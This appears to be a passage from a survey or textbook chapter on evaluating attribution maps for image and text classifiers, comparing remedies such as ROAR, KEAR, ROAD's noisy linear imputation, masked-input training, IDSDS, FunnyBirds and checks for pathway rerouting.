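SRG changes how an experimenter scores the removals, and the zero-feature image of Picard and colleagues changes what fills the gaps. In both cases the network still has to classify images unlike those it was trained on. Other researchers have retrained the network, disguised the gaps, or built images from which a part can be removed without leaving a gap.

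### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The score is the new network's accuracy on the altered test images. A lower score is better because it means the maps found the pixels the task depends on. Hooker and colleagues repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.

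They argue for retraining because a grey pixel is uninformative only to a network that has learned to ignore it. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with grey, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

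They also built a dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

In ROAR tests on photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back) did worse than a random order at every level of removal on all three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

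ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which takes 120 runs. It reports ROAR only for the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

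The more serious objection is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the left ear alone, although the right ear would serve equally well. A faithful map marks the left ear. When ROAR removes it, the retrained network learns to use the right ear and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map scores worse than an unfaithful one that marks both ears. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, whereas a test without retraining is specific to one model.

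Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the rest of the image may contain the same information. They suggest testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of that information is removed. In the two-ears example, that drop would show that the ears matter to the task, but not which ear the original network used.

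### Why good methods scored below chance

Redundancy alone can't easily explain why a map should do worse than a random order. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the problem to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores are removed last. These pixels can still contain a lot of information about the picture, which a new network can learn to use.

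Even parts of the object can receive negative scores. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a kite. Without the kite's tail, the logits are 2 for "kite" and 1 for "parachute", the only other class, so the probability of "kite" is 0.73. The tail adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for "parachute", which makes both logits 3 and the probability 0.50. The tail is evidence for a kite, but its attribution for the probability is negative because it is stronger evidence for a parachute. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. ROAR would leave the tail in the picture, and a retrained network could use it to recognise the kite.

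One of Hooker and colleagues' results fits this account. Squaring a map discards the signs, and it moved their three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better. But this improvement was much smaller than the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared, so discarding the signs doesn't explain that method's success.

Cai and colleagues propose KEAR (keep and retrain), which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest before retraining, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. KEAR relates to ROAR as LIF does to MIF. They also tested KAFT-C, which retrains only the final classification layer to save time and stay closer to the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than KEAR.

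On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, they reproduced ROAR's result that gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were all worse than random with 90% of the pixels removed. Integrated gradients ranked last of the three on MNIST and first on STL-10. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, whether they retrained the whole network, fine-tuned it or adjusted only the last layer.

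They then combined KAFT-C with a test that removes pixels in order of absolute score, again adjusting only the last layer, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. This resembles SRG with a partly retrained network, except that the two removal orders treat negative scores differently.

| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
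| Input times gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients did well on the ResNet but was barely better than random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that positive and negative contributions may cancel along the straight path from the reference to the image. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, if the image is at (1, 1) and the reference at (0, 0), the output is zero all along the path and integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero. But removing either feature alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path avoids the cancellation, which may be why the smoothed version scores well on both networks.

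The main evidence for the new protocol is that it ranks the methods as theory predicts, with integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above plain gradients. This reasoning is partly circular, since researchers run benchmarks to find out whether the theory holds in practice. The set-up also favours integrated gradients, because the experimenters filled the removed pixels with the same reference values that the method used. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels, and found that this hardly distinguished the methods. Adjusting only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unadapted to the altered pictures, so some of the artefacts that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain can return.

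### Filling that hides the mask

Retraining can also let the new network learn from the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. The new network can then answer by checking which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the paper in which Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), analyses this leak with information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that shows which pixels have gone, and $x'$ the filled image. Then

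$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate any classifier can be on the filled images. The first term on the right is the class information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filling makes the mask obvious, as a flat colour does, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

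The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small network could also distinguish mean-coloured pixels from original ones with almost no errors, so a classifier trained on such images has access to the mask.

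Their solution, noisy linear imputation, makes the gaps harder to find. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because some of those neighbours may also be missing, the method solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from detecting the exact averages.

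Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods, all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, and used rank correlation to measure how well different versions of the test agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| MIF and LIF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MIF and LIF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
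| With and without retraining, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it made little difference with the new filling. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Leakage also explains a reversal in the study. With mean-colour filling and retraining, smoothed integrated gradients was the worst of four methods on MIF and the best on LIF. Its masks revealed the class, which kept accuracy high in either removal order. High accuracy counts against a map on MIF but in its favour on LIF. With noisy linear filling, the method came first on both. The same leakage could inflate KEAR scores, because KEAR also rewards high accuracy and Cai and colleagues use a fixed replacement value.

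The information-theoretic argument is strongest for retrained networks, because it concerns what a classifier could learn from the filled images. A fixed network can use a bird-shaped hole only if it already responds to that shape, so the improvement without retraining may come as much from more natural-looking images as from a better-hidden mask. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but it turns a large gap into a smooth blur, as with the cv2 imputer. Some of the disagreement between MIF and LIF also comes from interactions between features, which we should not expect any filling to remove. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

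Cai and colleagues object to any change in the filling, because it may then no longer match the reference value that an attribution method uses. The same mismatch occurred in the two-pixel model.

### Training the network to expect missing parts

Another option is to train a single network on images with random parts missing before computing any attribution maps. Every method is then used to explain the same network and tested on it, and the training masks contain no information about the class because they are random.

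Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) developed this idea for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They first question the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs. They argue that there is no doubt about why a particular trained model's output fell, because the experimenter replaced some features and the model responded. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model.

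Their own objection is that the network's response depends on things an explanation should not reflect. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter "removes" a word by replacing it with a mask symbol that the network never saw in training. The network's output for that symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and every importance score compares the output for the real word with this arbitrary output.

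Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each training text, with a random 50 to 95% of the words removed and the label unchanged. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. When they removed words at test time, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than without this training, and four ways of removing a word gave almost the same results.

A plausible explanation for that last result is that a network trained to classify texts with missing words learns to estimate the class from the remaining words. This is what a conditional imputer is meant to do from outside the network. What marks a gap then doesn't matter, as long as the network can recognise it.

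Comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence when the most important words are removed, also changed after the training. It fell from 55.78 to 31.62 for explanations found by random search on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues attribute such falls to the ordinary network's fragility, since unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal drives its confidence to an extreme. The training also changed how some methods ranked. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a search method called Anchors was better than LIME at finding words sufficient for the prediction before the special training, but worse after it.

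Brocki and Chung (2023) applied the approach to photographs in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. They blacked out random pixels and small squares in about half of the training batches. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a collection of food pictures. Their score for a map is equivalent to SRG on a rescaled logit. The table shows their results on Food101.

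| Map | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |

With ordinary training, squared SmoothGrad came first and integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient. With masked training, all three signed methods scored more than twice as high as any unsigned method. The LIF curves explain this change. As the negative pixels were removed, the logit rose in the network trained with masks, as it should when evidence against a class is removed, but fell immediately in the ordinary network. Brocki and Chung suspect that artefacts had hidden the effect there.

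Both columns use SRG and the same black filling, so a ranking can depend on how the network was trained even when the score is two-sided and the imputer is fixed. The result also complicates the advice to rank pixels by absolute value, which helped input times gradient in Blücher and colleagues' benchmark. With an ordinary network, the signs may look useless because the test can't detect what they mean.

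The special training is needed only once, but it produces a different network, so anyone who wants to explain a network already in use learns only about a similar one. This doesn't matter if the specially trained network is the one that will be used. The masks used in training must also resemble those in the later test. Brocki and Chung compared their training with an existing technique that erases one random rectangle per image, and found that the logit still fell immediately under that technique when the least important pixels were removed first (LIF).

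### Removing one part at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, need a smaller change to the network because they never remove more than one patch. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on images of which half have one random patch missing. They then delete each patch in turn, restoring it before the next, and record the drop in the logit. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between these drops and the sums of the attributions in the patches, averaged over all images. For one image with $P$ patches and no ties,

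$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{m=1}^{P} d_m^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

where $d_m$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $m$. If a map of only four patches swaps the top two and ranks the rest correctly, $r = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

The fine-tuned network stays close to the original. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. Its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another common network, VGG-16. Fine-tuning took about seven hours.

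The ranking of methods hardly depended on the filling. Patches set to zero after the usual rescaling of colours gave a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from random colours and at 0.96 with the ranking from blur. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network separately for each filling, so this is further evidence that the colour of a gap has little effect on a network trained to recognise it. The ranking without fine-tuning correlated at 0.89 with the in-domain ranking, so fine-tuning moved some methods but largely preserved the order.

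No general-purpose method scored above 0.25 on ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, reached 0.797 with its built-in maps. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so the effect of deleting one patch is easy to predict. A high IDSDS can therefore result from a network with few interactions between patches, and not only from a good attribution method.

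Like sliding-window occlusion, the score also doesn't reward a map for marking two interchangeable patches as important. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the test simple. The test can't measure detail within a patch either, and with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well.

Pixel-flipping tests usually compute one map for the intact image and use it for every removal. When Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after each removal, the signed versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients moved ahead of their absolute versions. A map can therefore be right about the intact image but out of date once half the image is missing. Deleting only a single patch also avoids this problem.

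Synthetic images can avoid the need to fill in removed pixels. FunnyBirds, a dataset from 2023, contains computer-generated birds made of separate parts. To test whether a network relies on the beak, an experimenter generates the same bird without one, so the background shows in its place. The drop in the output measures the part's importance, and a good map should give the part a matching score. Hesse and colleagues credit FunnyBirds with familiar test images, no leakage through masks and fair comparisons between networks, and list its lack of natural images as its only shortcoming.

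Integrated gradients did best with a black reference image on the synthetic birds of FunnyBirds, but with random uniform references on the photographs of ImageNet. A reference chosen on FunnyBirds would therefore have been the wrong one for ImageNet, at least by these two tests.

### Comparing equal amounts of input

Pixel-flipping removes the same number of features for every map at each step. Some tests for language models don't, which can distort a comparison, as Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They criticise Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which use attribution scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text with a probability of 0.9 in Soft-NS and disappears with that probability in Soft-NC. The experimenter then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change.

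Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The Soft-NS test keeps 1.5 words on average for the first method and 2.4 for the second. The second may preserve the prediction better simply because more of the text is left.

Huang and Chan raise all the scores of a method to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

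$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first method's scores stay the same. The second method needs $\alpha \approx 3.28$, which changes its scores to 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31, so it also keeps 1.5 words on average. The final score is the area under the curve produced by repeating the test for many values of $\pi$.

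In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, the method that Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper did well when the test removed the important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. The two directions therefore still give different results when the amount removed is equal. The test also equalises only the number of words, and keeping "terrible" in a film review preserves more meaning than keeping "the". It still replaces the missing words with zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

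Huang and Chan run the test once with attention weights recomputed for the altered text and once with the weights fixed at their original values, a choice that image benchmarks lack. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each word draws on the others, and they change when words are removed. Fixing them is meant to show what the words contributed to the original calculation, without the model adjusting to the gaps.

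### The same output by a different route

Pixel-flipping can also change which internal features a network uses. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that an insertion test can restore the class probability through different features, which they call pathway rerouting.

To provoke it, they searched directly for the map with the best insertion score. They adjusted a series of nested masks, each keeping more of the image than the last, to make the target class score as high as possible under every mask. They then averaged the masks to produce an ordinary attribution map. These maps had the highest insertion scores in the study, but they were noisy and fragmented. The same search could also make a network predict the target class from an entirely black image.

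They then checked whether the scores depended on the features behind the original prediction. Using the intact image, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. They repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and compared the areas under the curves:

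$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area without the channels}}{\text{insertion area with them}}$$

If the model uses the same channels for the partly filled images as for the intact one, $\rho$ should be low. For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was between 0.79 and 0.82, so about four fifths of the insertion score remained without the channels that had supported the original prediction.

Zhang and McMillan reduce rerouting by restricting the search. Their filter, ClipGrad, blocks any adjustment that would move an internal activation further from its value for the intact image. The restricted maps were more coherent and depended more on the original channels, but had somewhat lower insertion scores. The activations were closer to their intact-image values partly because the filter enforces this. The fall in $\rho$ is better evidence, since the researchers choose the channels without looking at any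 map.

The check shares a weakness with pixel removal, because it switches off a channel by setting it to zero, and zero is a replacement value just as black is in an image. Zhang and McMillan rejected the average activation as a replacement because it could add feature-like signals and push $\rho$ above 1. Their main result also concerns maps built to maximise insertion, so it shows that a high score can come from rerouting, but not that an ordinary method's high score usually does. The result matters most for methods that search for or learn maps using these same measures, such as MDA and AHA.

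### What each approach changes

Most of these remedies deal with one or two causes of conflicting rankings, and several can be combined. Noisy linear filling, for example, works with either removal order and needs no new training.

| Approach | What it changes | Cause of disagreement it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | the model: a new one for each method and removal level | inputs unlike the training data |
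| KEAR and KAFT-C | the model, and which pixels remain | unfamiliar inputs; information left in pixels with negative scores |
| ROAD | the input: a filling that blends in | leakage through the shape of the mask |
| Training with masked inputs | the model: one for all methods | unfamiliar inputs; differences between fillings |
| IDSDS | the model and the score | unfamiliar inputs; damage that builds up over many removals |
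| FunnyBirds | the data | artefacts and leakage from filled regions |
| Fixed retaining probability | the score | unequal amounts of input removed |
| Clean-channel test ($\rho$) | the score: a check inside the network | high outputs that depend on different internal features |
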